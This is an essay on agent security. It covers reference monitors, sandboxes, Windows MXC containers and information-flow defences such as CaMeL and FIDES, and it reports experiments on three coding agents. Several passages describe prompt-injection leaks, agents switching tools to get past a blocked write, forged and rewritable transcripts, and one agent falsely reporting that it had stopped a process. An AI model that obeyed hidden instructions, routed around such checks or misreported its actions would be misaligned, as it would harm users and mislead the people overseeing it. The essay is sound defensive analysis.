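The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main obstacle as a malicious user who is authorized to log in and run programs. Guards and passwords can't stop this user, so protection has to come from the software that controls what each running program can access. An agent that has read a hostile email is in a similar position, because it already works inside the user's account.

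Anderson's panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether it may do so, and refuses if it may not. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nothing can bypass it. If a system suspends the checks for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
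- Nothing it checks can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware kept each program inside its own memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input or output, and most of it ran with that check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

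Anderson put little trust in break-in tests as evidence of safety, because testers who get in have found a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. The same caution applies to the low attack success rates that AI companies report for their newest models.

### Four places to put a rule

Suppose the user wants her agent to delete files only in a folder called Screenshots. Her software could enforce that rule in at least four places, with very different results:

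| Where the rule is | Can the agent bypass it? | Can the agent or an attacker tamper with it? | Can engineers verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| In a second model that judges each action | Not if the software sends it every action | Yes, through the text it reads | No |
| In the code of one tool | Yes, through any other tool that can delete files | Not if the agent can't change the code | Yes |
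| In the kernel | No, for files on that machine | Not without a kernel bug or administrator rights | The rule, yes. The whole kernel, only if it is very small |

A model usually follows a rule in its prompt, but no code checks whether it has, and the rule shares the context with any text that contradicts it. Li and colleagues judge that such rules fail all three criteria. They give partial credit on one criterion to training a model to rank instructions by source, because it makes bypass rarer, but no credit on the other two. Security staff at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organization, reached the same view in guidance for companies. They write that "the model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

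A second model that judges the first model's actions is harder to bypass, because ordinary software can send it every proposed action and block whatever it rejects. But the judge has to read the action, and perhaps the web page that prompted it, so an attacker's text can reach it too. Its weights are also as impossible to check as the first model's. A judge is therefore a poor substitute for a boundary, but it is a useful addition because it can catch suspicious requests that no fixed rule covers.

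A check inside a tool can compare a path with the permitted folder in a few lines of code, which a programmer can verify in minutes. But the agent can bypass the check if it has another tool that runs arbitrary commands. AIOS's privilege groups had the same weakness, because agents could go around the library that applied them.

Checking every tool call at the point where the software receives it, rather than inside one tool, closes part of the gap. The guidance that Help Net Security describes identifies this as the most important place for a rule, and recommends refusing any call that no rule explicitly permits. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor for agents, points out that a check at this point still covers only the text of a command such as `python3 setup.py`, not what the script does when it runs.

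The kernel can also stop the script, because any deletion on the machine ends in a system call that the kernel can refuse, whatever tool or program the agent uses. On the third criterion, the kernel's advantage is smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues give operating-system sandboxes the top score because people can check the sandbox's policy in advance, but Anderson also wanted assurance about the mechanism, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Linux falls far short of the standard that GCOS III failed, though a kernel like seL4 can meet it. An attacker still needs a kernel bug to escape a Linux sandbox but can override a prompt with a persuasive sentence, so the sandbox is a far better boundary.

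### An agent measured against an operating-system textbook

Li and colleagues used Anderson's criteria to examine agents as though they were operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, grouped them into 19 subsystems such as memory, files and networking, and looked for a counterpart of each in product documentation, source code and research on agents. Because the list came from outside the field, it could reveal protections that nobody had thought to build. Each mechanism received a verdict:

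| Verdict | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | Exists, but depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | Keeping the agent inside a project folder |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Exists, but works so differently that the usual reasoning fails | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text and not its running state |
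| Novel | Has no equivalent in an operating system | 9 | Tokens, a resource that is also money |

The counts add up to 125 because nine mechanisms have two verdicts. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, only 4 are protections, and all 4 work at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on. Li and colleagues found almost nothing inside the agent that separates one task, document or extension from another.

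The figure of 65 does not measure danger, because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege levels. Some of the gaps also matter less because the agent runs on a real operating system, which can limit the whole agent's memory even if the agent can't limit its own tasks. The researchers reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by reading and reasoning alone. They tested 25 and changed 2, both from missing to degraded. They calculate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of all the mechanisms would still be missing, though they did not choose the 25 at random.

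### What the boundaries did in thirteen experiments

The tests covered three command-line programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access, and all three agents used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually in five runs per test. Five identical results are weak evidence because they are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

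Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI can all confine file changes to a project folder. By default, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval, and both restrictions held. In a mode that skips approvals, only Gemini CLI still blocked writes outside the folder, and it blocked only those made with its file tool. There was no attacker in the five runs with a real model, but Gemini CLI wrote the file through its command-line tool every time. In four of those runs, the model switched to that tool to finish its task after the file tool had blocked the write.

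Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address, but the command-line tools in both, and in Codex CLI, reached an internal address without any check. When the model was free to choose, Codex CLI reached that address in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one. Claude Code never tried, but that was the model's choice, and nothing would have blocked the attempt.

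Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model approve actions. When Li and colleagues simulated a failure of this judge model with garbled, empty or missing replies, the software blocked the action every time, as it should. The judges also approved nearly all the harmless actions in the test. But both judges read text that the agent writes, and Codex CLI stores its judge's verdict in a file that the agent can change. The researchers didn't try to persuade either judge to approve a harmful action, so the experiment doesn't show how easy that would be.

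Saved records were a weaker boundary. An agent keeps a transcript of each session and loads it when the user resumes work. In all 24 runs, the three agents loaded a forged entry as though the user had typed it, without checking where it came from. Forging an entry requires the ability to change the user's files, so a stranger can't do it from outside. But Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in the mode without approvals, so either agent, after following a hostile instruction, could leave instructions for its own next session. A resumed session did not regain the earlier session's permission mode, so that part of the boundary held.

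When an agent started a helper agent, the helper inherited its permissions unchanged. In all 45 runs, the helper could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Having a helper read a web page therefore gives the parent no protection unless someone restricts the helper separately. The helper's report returns to the parent with a label identifying its sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI prevented a false label inside the report from passing as a real one, but Codex CLI did not.

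Stopping a task was unreliable too. Codex CLI stopped the right process, but Gemini CLI could list background processes and had no tool to stop them. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the process kept running, which could mislead a user trying to interrupt a mistaken deletion.

In several tests, the model's careful behavior hid a missing boundary. Most of the agents' tools would overwrite a file that someone else had just changed, but the model preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file first. A test that checked only outcomes would have missed this flaw. A later model, or the same model after reading a hostile email, may not take the same care to preserve the edit.

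These findings apply to particular versions of three products, running unattended. Li and colleagues reported the behaviour to the companies, and some of it may have changed since.

### Five problems without an operating-system counterpart

For most of the gaps, operating systems offer a solution that agent developers could copy. Li and colleagues single out five where they think copying won't work, because the usual solution relies on something agents don't have:

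- The agent writes its own audit log, whereas a kernel writes the log of what programs do.
- A resumed session trusts whatever it loads.
- The agent has no clock of its own. It learns the time from text, which someone else may have written.
- Errors arrive as sentences for the model to interpret. An operating system returns a numbered code, which can't contain instructions.
- Tokens cost money, so an attack that exhausts them also runs up a bill.

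The clock problem was narrower than expected. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs because the model checked the computer's clock, but the model accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

Error messages are probably the most distinctive problem. When `unlink` fails, the program receives a number with a meaning defined in the kernel's documentation. An agent's tool might instead return a message that suggests a remedy, and the model may follow it. In one experiment, the refusal from Claude Code's judge included a note that the agent could try another tool.

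The other three look less new. Ordinary programs also write their own logs, and many load saved files without checking who changed them. Cloud customers have long faced large bills when an attacker or a bug consumes computing time, and set spending limits in response. These precedents suggest developers can fix much of this with familiar methods, as long as the fix is outside the agent.

### Is an agent "in effect at ring 0"?

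Li and colleagues use the phrase for the authority of a user account, and their experiments show that this is much less than the authority of kernel mode (ring 0). Codex CLI's default sandbox works because the kernel can refuse the agent's system calls, but code that really ran in kernel mode could switch the sandbox off.

Agents run in user mode, so the kernel can already act as their reference monitor. Users mostly don't configure it to do so, because an agent that can reach everything is more convenient. If agents ran in kernel mode, no software on the same machine could reliably contain them, and the only remedy would be to move them out of the kernel.

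The phrase is a more accurate description of the inside of the agent, where everything the model reads has the same privilege level. Approval prompts and sandboxes reduce the whole agent's authority, but they don't give a web page less privilege than anything else the model reads.

The broader claim that an agent *is* an operating system also stretches the term. Li and colleagues require an operating system to share resources among several activities, control access to them through a fixed interface, and keep information between sessions. A web browser does all of that, but few people would call it an operating system. Agents also meet the second condition only loosely, because a command can reach files without passing the agent's own checks. The comparison with browsers is still encouraging, because they also run in user mode, and their developers have learned to run each website's code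 in a separate process that the kernel restricts to a few permissions. Agent developers could do the same for the parts of an agent that read untrusted text.

### Three proposals for an agent kernel

Three papers from 2026 each propose a new layer, outside the agent's model, that would serve as the reference monitor for agents. They differ in how much of the existing operating system they would keep.

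Sharma and Shah would keep all of the existing operating system and add a layer of ordinary services on Linux or Windows. These services check each action a model proposes and run the approved ones in a sandbox. If the checking service or the log fails, the layer refuses any action that would change the outside world. They concede that an agent with direct access to a tool or the network could bypass the layer, so they want the operating system's own controls to block every other route.

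Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, also build on the conventional kernel, but tie their layer to it more closely. An agent reaches its model, its tools and its stored memory only through three interfaces that the layer controls. Before a tool starts, the layer works out which files and network addresses it needs and installs that list in Linux through eBPF, where it binds the tool and every process the tool starts. Permissions combine by intersection (∩), which keeps only what all the sets have in common:

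effective permissions = developer's limit ∩ operator's limit ∩ limit for the current context

Adding another policy can only shrink the list of what a tool may do, so one careless setting can't override a stricter one. The kernel enforces this list exactly, but the way the layer builds it is a weakness, because a language model helps decide what to allow in ambiguous cases. Another model filters the text that reaches the agent. Zou and colleagues leave both models out of their formal list of trusted components, but count them as trusted when they discuss the design's limits. Both belong on the formal list, because a wrong answer from either can let an attack through.

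*AgenticOS*, whose designers mostly work at Tencent, would replace all the usual system calls, including those that open files and network connections. An agent would instead declare its task in advance in a manifest and receive only the functions listed there, such as reading a named document or sending a message. If the manifest doesn't list a network function, the agent's environment doesn't contain one to misuse. A separate gateway holds the passwords and handles all outside connections. The design is hard to adopt because existing software would not run in this environment without changes.

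| Design | What has to work correctly | Are any models trusted? | Built and measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Shah | The code that checks permissions and tool calls, the sandbox controls, the log, and the operating system underneath | No, though they accept that some policies may rely on a classifier's output | Nothing. They propose criteria and test scenarios |
| Zou and colleagues | A registry of agent identities, the local layer, its three interfaces, cryptographic code, Linux and its eBPF system | Yes, two | No measurements of speed or resistance to attack yet, and no machine-checked proofs |
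| *AgenticOS* | A minimal kernel, the components that check requests and build each environment, the gateway, the library of permitted functions, the hardware | None named, though the component that interprets requests is complex | Nothing. It is a conceptual design |

By Anderson's third criterion, *AgenticOS* has the best starting point because its innermost kernel would do very little. But the code that interprets manifests is also part of the boundary, and *AgenticOS* acknowledges that this code is more complex. Zou and colleagues say that their trusted base is large and that they haven't minimized it. The papers provide evidence about where a boundary should go, but someone would have to build these systems and attack them to test whether it holds.

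### File writes and the purposes behind them

All three designs have a problem that better enforcement can't fix. A call to `unlink` looks the same to the kernel whether it deletes an unwanted screenshot or the passport photograph, and whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email. Zou and colleagues call enforcement at this level "semantically blind".

The kernel can fully enforce rules that apply whatever the agent is trying to do, such as "never write outside this folder" and "never connect to any server but this one". Enforcing rules that depend on purpose, such as "delete only what I no longer need", requires information from outside the kernel.

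A manifest relies on a declaration, which may be false or too broad. *AgenticOS* accepts that no program can determine the true intent of arbitrary code. Even a truthful manifest for the screenshot task would leave the passport photograph exposed, as would a capability for the Pictures folder. Steps that are each permitted can also leak data when combined, for example when an assistant may both read the inbox and send mail. *AgenticOS* would label data by source, check where it ends up, and ask a person to approve risky combinations. Sharma and Shah would check the history of an agent's actions, but note that this may bring back the probabilistic judgements they wanted to keep out of the boundary.

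Unlike the three proposals, Hempel and colleagues' approach comes with a working system and measurements. It separates confinement, which ensures that nothing leaves the agent's environment without passing through the monitor, from authorization, which decides what the monitor lets through. Confinement has to hold even if the agent is entirely hostile. For authorization, the monitor can postpone a decision until there is more evidence.

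Their example is a programming agent that follows an online guide and adds a hook to a project. A hook is a small script that runs automatically whenever the programmer saves a new version. Many legitimate projects have hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Instead, the monitor writes the hook to a temporary copy that only the agent can use, and lets the agent continue. When the hook later runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the monitor blocks the transmission and a judge then discards the hook, which was never in the user's real files.

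The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and the monitor runs outside it. A written policy states which sources to trust, which data is sensitive and where that data may go. The policy settles most cases, and a judge, by default a language model, decides only the ones it leaves open. Fooling the judge can let through an action in one of those open cases, but it can't create another way out of the virtual machine.

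On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools, the monitor reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection (85.1% against 82.7%). When Hempel and colleagues set the monitor to refuse everything the policy left open, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. The judge therefore restored most of the agent's usefulness without measurably weakening security, at least on this benchmark. The monitor added about 2 milliseconds to a file operation, far less than the time a model takes to write a sentence.

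These results depend on the agent not deliberately disguising where its data came from, and on the evidence appearing before an action becomes irreversible. Running the hook produced that evidence, but deleting a passport photograph would not, because nothing the agent does afterwards reveals that the user wanted to keep it. The monitor would hold the deletion, find nothing suspicious and probably release it.

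### Audit records

The experiments showed that some agents can rewrite their own transcripts, which contain the request, the tool calls and the model's explanations. People investigating a mistake that got past a boundary would naturally look at the transcript first, but it is weak evidence in a dispute about who caused a loss if a misled agent could have edited it.

A log that the kernel writes is much harder to falsify. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to record the processes that an agent starts and the files they touch. It trusts the Linux kernel and the hardware but treats the agent's software as potentially hostile. Such a log can show that a certain process deleted `IMG_2041.png` at 10:42, but it can't show why, for the same reason that the kernel couldn't judge the deletion when it happened.

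An investigator needs both kinds of record and a way to match them. Sharma and Shah propose giving each action an identifier that also appears in the operating system's log. Their own log would hold the proposed action, the decision and the reason for it, and the software could add entries but never change them. The guidance that Help Net Security reports recommends storing every prompt, tool call and response in a log that can't be altered either. Zou and colleagues also propose comparing the agent's plan with its logged actions, which would expose steps that the agent claimed but never performed. In the incident where Gemini CLI moved files into a folder that didn't exist, this comparison could have flagged the failed step afterwards.

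A complete log of what an assistant read is itself sensitive, because it contains the user's emails and documents. Storing it where the agent can't reach it may mean sending it to a company's server, which loses some of the privacy that local inference offers.

Li and colleagues also want logs to link each action to the input that caused it, so that an investigator could trace a deletion to a particular email. Software can record which texts were in the context when the model acted. Identifying one as the cause is harder, because the model draws on the whole context for every token. An investigator could remove the email and run the request again, but the output varies between runs, so they would need many repetitions to show that the email made the difference.

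## Containers and data-flow rules: limiting what a misled model can do

Since late 2025, Microsoft has been adding enforced limits for agents to Windows. The newest, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), can restrict an agent to certain folders and websites even after a hostile email has misled it. A container doesn't control what the agent does with the files it is allowed to use, so researchers have also developed rules that track data from its source to its destination.

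### Separate accounts and consent for folders

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) describes two protections for agents that operate a user's apps. Each agent acts through its own standard Windows account and runs in an agent workspace, a contained environment with a separate desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop.

A month later the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS". But Microsoft warned on its support page for the new features that text hidden in a document or an app's interface could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Microsoft left the features off by default.

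The user shares a folder with the agent much as she would with a relative who has an account on the same PC, and she can withdraw access later. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) also introduced an ID for each agent, so that anyone reading the logs can tell its actions from hers. Agents can also use connectors, which are tools that apps offer through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. A proxy in Windows checks the identity and permissions behind each call and logs the call. Developers have to sign their connectors and declare in advance the minimum access each one needs.

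Microsoft explained in December 2025 that an agent could not access a user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures or Videos folders without the user's consent. The user could allow access always, decide each time or refuse, but the choice applied to all six folders at once. A user who wanted help with screenshots in Pictures also had to let the agent read any tax returns in Documents.

### Four kinds of container

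MXC lets developers set narrower limits. Microsoft released an early preview in June 2026, described in its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), and the finished version on 7 October. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files but only read the server's configuration. If the model decides that changing the configuration is the fastest way to finish, the container is supposed to block the change.

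Users can't switch MXC on in the Windows settings, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out. Developers build it into their own programs. They write a JSON policy file that lists the folders the agent may read or change and the network destinations it may reach, and they can also block access to the clipboard or the screen. The agent can't edit this file. MXC translates the file into the controls of one of four kinds of container.

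A process container is an ordinary process with fewer rights than the user's other programs. In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) used the preview's source code to trace how MXC sets one up. MXC gives the container its own security identity, which starts with almost no access, and then adds the permissions in the policy. Windows creates the process but doesn't let it run until the limits on the clipboard and screen are in place, so none of the agent's code runs without them.

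A session container uses a separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard. The agent can operate graphical apps there, but it can't type into the user's windows or show a fake login page on her desktop. It also can't access her saved secrets or settings, and someone has to share each folder it needs.

A Linux container runs Linux tools through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). In the preview, the container ran inside a small virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The experimental micro virtual machine (micro-VM) similarly runs a single task in a minimal machine, which the processor's virtualization hardware separates from the rest of Windows.

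| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A restricted identity that Windows checks | Code that a model has just written | Little time or memory, but the weakest separation |
| Session | A different account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and graphical apps | The resources of a second session, and more setting up |
| Linux | A Linux environment inside WSL | Programming with Linux tools | Memory for WSL, and no use for agents that operate Windows apps |
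| Micro-VM | A machine with its own kernel | Sensitive data and untrusted code | About 100 milliseconds to start and 100 MB of memory, in one version |

The figures for the micro-VM come from the notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, which cite the project's documentation. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to an agent whose model needs 40 milliseconds or more for each token. Memory use matters more, since ten such machines would take a gigabyte.

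A policy that is too strict stops the agent from finishing its task, so MXC has three modes to help developers find out what the agent needs. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, enforcement mode blocks everything outside the policy. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records them in a report. Permissive mode records them but allows them, so it offers no protection beyond Windows's other controls. Only process containers on Windows produce these reports.

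### Which tools run inside

A container limits only the code that runs inside it. Developers can put a whole agent in one, or only the commands its model writes. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a programming agent that runs in the user's session but can run its tool calls in containers.

GitHub Copilot's sandbox, which uses MXC, has a gap of this kind. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the sandbox covers terminal commands and any processes they start, but not the built-in file tools, which rely on the editor's own permission checks, according to the documentation page *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. Copilot's command-line version works similarly. According to the notes *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, its file tools run within the main program, which has no sandbox, and follow the policy only on a best-effort basis.

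If Copilot runs a script that tries to delete a file outside the project, Windows blocks the deletion. If Copilot uses its built-in file tool instead, only Copilot's own code can block it, so a bug in that code would expose the user's files. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI had the opposite gap, because its file tool stayed within the project folder but its command-line tool did not.

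Other products isolate different parts of the agent. Simular applies MXC to the shell commands of its agent Sai, while OpenClaw runs its main components in MXC. Anthropic's Claude Cowork doesn't use MXC but, as Holmwood notes, runs the whole agent in a full Linux virtual machine. IlSoftware.it reports that OpenAI's Codex already supports MXC and that Claude Code will follow. Buyers can learn little from knowing that a product uses a container until its developer states which of the agent's tools the container covers.

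### Flaws in the containers themselves

Process and session containers share the Windows kernel with the user's own programs, so a kernel bug could let an agent escape from either. One reason Microsoft gave in June for adding micro-VMs was research showing that language models are learning to escape sandboxes. An agent in a micro-VM would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

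Mistakes can also occur when MXC turns a policy into actual limits. Holmwood found one in the preview's session containers. Sharing a folder also shared everything beneath it, so a careless request for the top of a drive would have exposed the whole drive. Microsoft added a filter to remove such requests, but according to a comment in the code, it was an emergency measure and could be bypassed by writing the same path another way.

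During the preview, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC policy as a security boundary yet and said that some policies its tools generated were too permissive. It removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the general release. The notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* still recommend relying on MXC only against accidents, partly because removing the warning changed none of the containers. They also report a count of about 350,000 lines of code, though one programmer replied that at least half were comments and tests. Even half of that is far too much for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted, which would also have to cover the Windows kernel.

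The design looks sound against accidents. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that if Windows can't enforce a block on a folder, Copilot doesn't run the command. Permission for a folder also doesn't extend to the targets of links inside it. This limit could have saved the 48,218 files that an agent deleted by following junctions out of a test folder, if those files were outside the permitted folders and the agent deleted them with a command.

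### An agent with one folder and one website

Suppose Anna asks an agent to upload last year's tax statement to her accountant's website. A simplified policy for the task might contain these rules:

```
may read:    C:\Users\Anna\Documents
may change:  a temporary folder
may reach:   portal.example.com
```

One of the PDFs in Documents came from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction, which the model follows. If the whole agent runs in the container and every rule holds, the outcome depends on what the instruction requests:

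| What the misled agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete or encrypt the files in Documents | Blocked, because it may only read them |
| Read the passwords saved in Anna's browser | Blocked, because they are outside Documents |
| Install a program that runs at every startup | Blocked, because it can't change the necessary files or settings |
| Send a document to the attacker's website | Blocked, because the policy names only one site |
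| Upload a medical letter to the accountant's website | Allowed |
| Upload a document to an account that the attacker has on that website | Allowed |
| Give Anna a false summary of a contract | Allowed |

The fourth result is less certain on Windows than on other systems. Copilot enforces its rules about websites through a proxy, a program that relays connections and blocks forbidden ones. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces every connection through the proxy. On Windows, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot relies on programs to follow the proxy settings. A program that ignores them, which could be a script written by a misled model, can connect directly. For tasks that don't need the internet, it is safer to switch off outbound connections.

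Even a perfect rule about which websites the agent may contact would let it upload the wrong document. The policy lets the agent read every document and contact the portal, but doesn't restrict which documents it may send there. If the site belongs to the accountant alone, he receives a letter he shouldn't have. A cloud drive is more dangerous because the attacker can also have an account there and put its login details in the hidden instruction.

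The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a leak against Claude Cowork in January 2026. Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed, blocking most of the internet but allowing connections to Anthropic's own servers. A file with hidden instructions led the agent to upload one of the user's documents to those servers using the attacker's access key, which put the document in the attacker's account.

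Copilot's rule for passwords and access tokens is stricter than a list of approved sites because it ties each password or token to the places that may receive it. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to approved sites. For Git, the version-control program, the proxy also checks the repository's path. A misled script never has the real token, so it can't send it to an attacker, though it can still misuse the token's authority at an approved site.

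### Following data from source to destination

A data-flow rule does the same for everything an agent handles. Software attaches labels to each piece of data that record where it came from and who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result gets both sets of sources and only the readers they have in common:

sources(result) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

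A message may then go out only if every recipient is among its permitted readers:

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

If Anna's tax statement has the readers {Anna, accountant} and her medical letter has {Anna, doctor}, the agent can upload the statement to the accountant but not the letter. It can't upload either file to the attacker's account. The upload tool has to identify the receiving account, not just the website.

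The source labels guard against forged instructions. For example, a rule might forbid using text from a stranger to decide who receives a payment.

Language models make these labels hard to use. If the model's context contains one email from a stranger, the software has to list that stranger as a source of everything the model writes afterwards, because any of it may depend on the email. An assistant that reads email all day would soon be unable to do anything that requires a trusted source. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, deal with this by controlling which text the model reads before it decides what to do.

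### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models, an idea that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Anna writes, "Send my accountant the document he asked for in his last email." The first model receives her request and a list of tools, but never the email. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

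```
email    = last_email(accountant)
name     = ask_second_model(email, "Which file does he want?")
document = find_file(name)
send_email(accountant, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, another model reads the email. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program specifies, here a file name. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

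A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox now has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the second model can't add one. The email can still affect the values the program uses. A forged email might name a scan of Anna's passport as the file to send. The program would find the scan and try to send it, but the policy would block the last line, which sends it, unless the accountant is allowed to read that file. If the policy blocks it, CaMeL can ask Anna to decide.

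On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hempel and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, so a 20-second answer on the laptop in the earlier example would take close to a minute.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If Anna asks the agent to "do whatever the plumber's email says", the first model can't write a program without knowing what the email says. CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of an answer, so a stranger's document can still make a summary false.

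The program's behaviour can also leak information. Suppose a program visits a web page only if a private letter mentions an illness. The page's owner learns something about the letter from the visit, even though the request contains none of its text. CaMeL has a strict mode that treats everything inside such a conditional branch as depending on the letter. This blocks more leaks but also more legitimate actions.

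### FIDES: hide the text until the model needs it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES maintains a label for the whole context, which becomes untrusted once the model reads an untrusted email. One policy then refuses any later tool call that requires a trusted decision. A second policy checks whether the recipients of data leaving the system are allowed to read it.

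To keep the context trusted for as long as possible, FIDES stores a tool's result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, much as IntentOS keeps file names out of its plans. If the model needs information about the contents, it can have a separate model answer a restricted question, such as whether an email mentions a tax statement. It can also read the variable in full, but it then loses the ability to take some actions.

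Restricting the model's answer limits how much information an attacker can send through it. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among forty file names carries log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Neither has room for an instruction, but a choice of file name can still pick out the passport photograph, so the policy also has to cover what happens to the chosen file.

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much their steps depend on untrusted data. Summarizing an email and sending the summary to its author always takes the same steps. Other tasks need a restricted answer before the agent can continue. In the hardest tasks, the data determines the steps, as in the plumber's email. FIDES completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks with its policies in force, but the hardest ones often remain blocked unless someone relaxes the policy.

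### Assistants that have to see the screen

Data-flow rules suit AgentDojo's agents, which call named tools with arguments. But an assistant that taps buttons usually looks at the screen before every step, and anything on the screen may come from a stranger. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) have the model write a complete plan, with branches for what it might encounter, before it sees the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still change what the screen shows to steer the agent into a planned branch that is wrong for the situation.

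The loss is much larger than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, though the benchmarks and models differ. The loss gives app makers a security reason to offer declared functions. Hempel and colleagues' monitor also uses rules about sources and destinations, but it avoided a comparable loss only by letting a judge model decide the cases its rules left undecided.

Data-flow rules don't prevent an ordinary mistake such as deleting the passport photograph, because the request comes from Anna and nothing leaves the machine.

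### Who writes the policies

With MXC, an agent's developer normally writes the policy, and an employer can add restrictions. Exame stresses that the technology only enforces the rules, and that each company still has to decide, for example, which folders a customer-service agent may open. At the October release, controls through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices, were still to come. By 20 November, Nair (2026) was explaining them to administrators in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. In Copilot, an employer's list of websites can only narrow the user's own list.

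Home users have no administrator, so they mostly depend on the defaults. Copilot's sandbox is off unless the user or an employer turns it on. When it is on, commands can reach the internet, use Git with the user's credentials, and read the settings of programming tools, including any access tokens stored there. Credential masking doesn't cover those settings, so a misled model could run a command that reads a token and sends it to any website. GitHub chose these defaults so that common tasks, such as installing packages and publishing code, would work. A stricter sandbox would protect programmers better, but many would probably turn it off the first time an installation failed.

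By default, Copilot can also request permission to rerun a blocked command with fewer restrictions. If the user approves a full bypass, the command runs outside the sandbox and may receive her real credentials. Blocked commands are common in programming, so these requests can cause the same approval fatigue as other prompts.

Developers can base a policy on a record of what the agent used. MXC has an audit option that produces one automatically, but it switches the sandbox off for that run, and Microsoft advises against using it with untrusted code. A record also includes everything the agent accessed, even what it didn't need. If the agent searched all of Documents to find one tax statement, the resulting policy would allow access to all of Documents.

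Data-flow rules take even more work to write, because someone has to decide who may read each file. An email already has a list of recipients, and a shared document has a list of members, but most files on a home computer have only an owner. If the default is that nobody else may read them, Anna gets a prompt whenever the agent sends anything. If the default is that all her contacts may read them, the agent can send the medical letter to her accountant.

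A simpler option for the tax statement is for Anna to copy it into an empty folder and give the agent access to that folder alone. A misled agent could still upload the statement to the wrong account, but it would have none of her other documents to leak.
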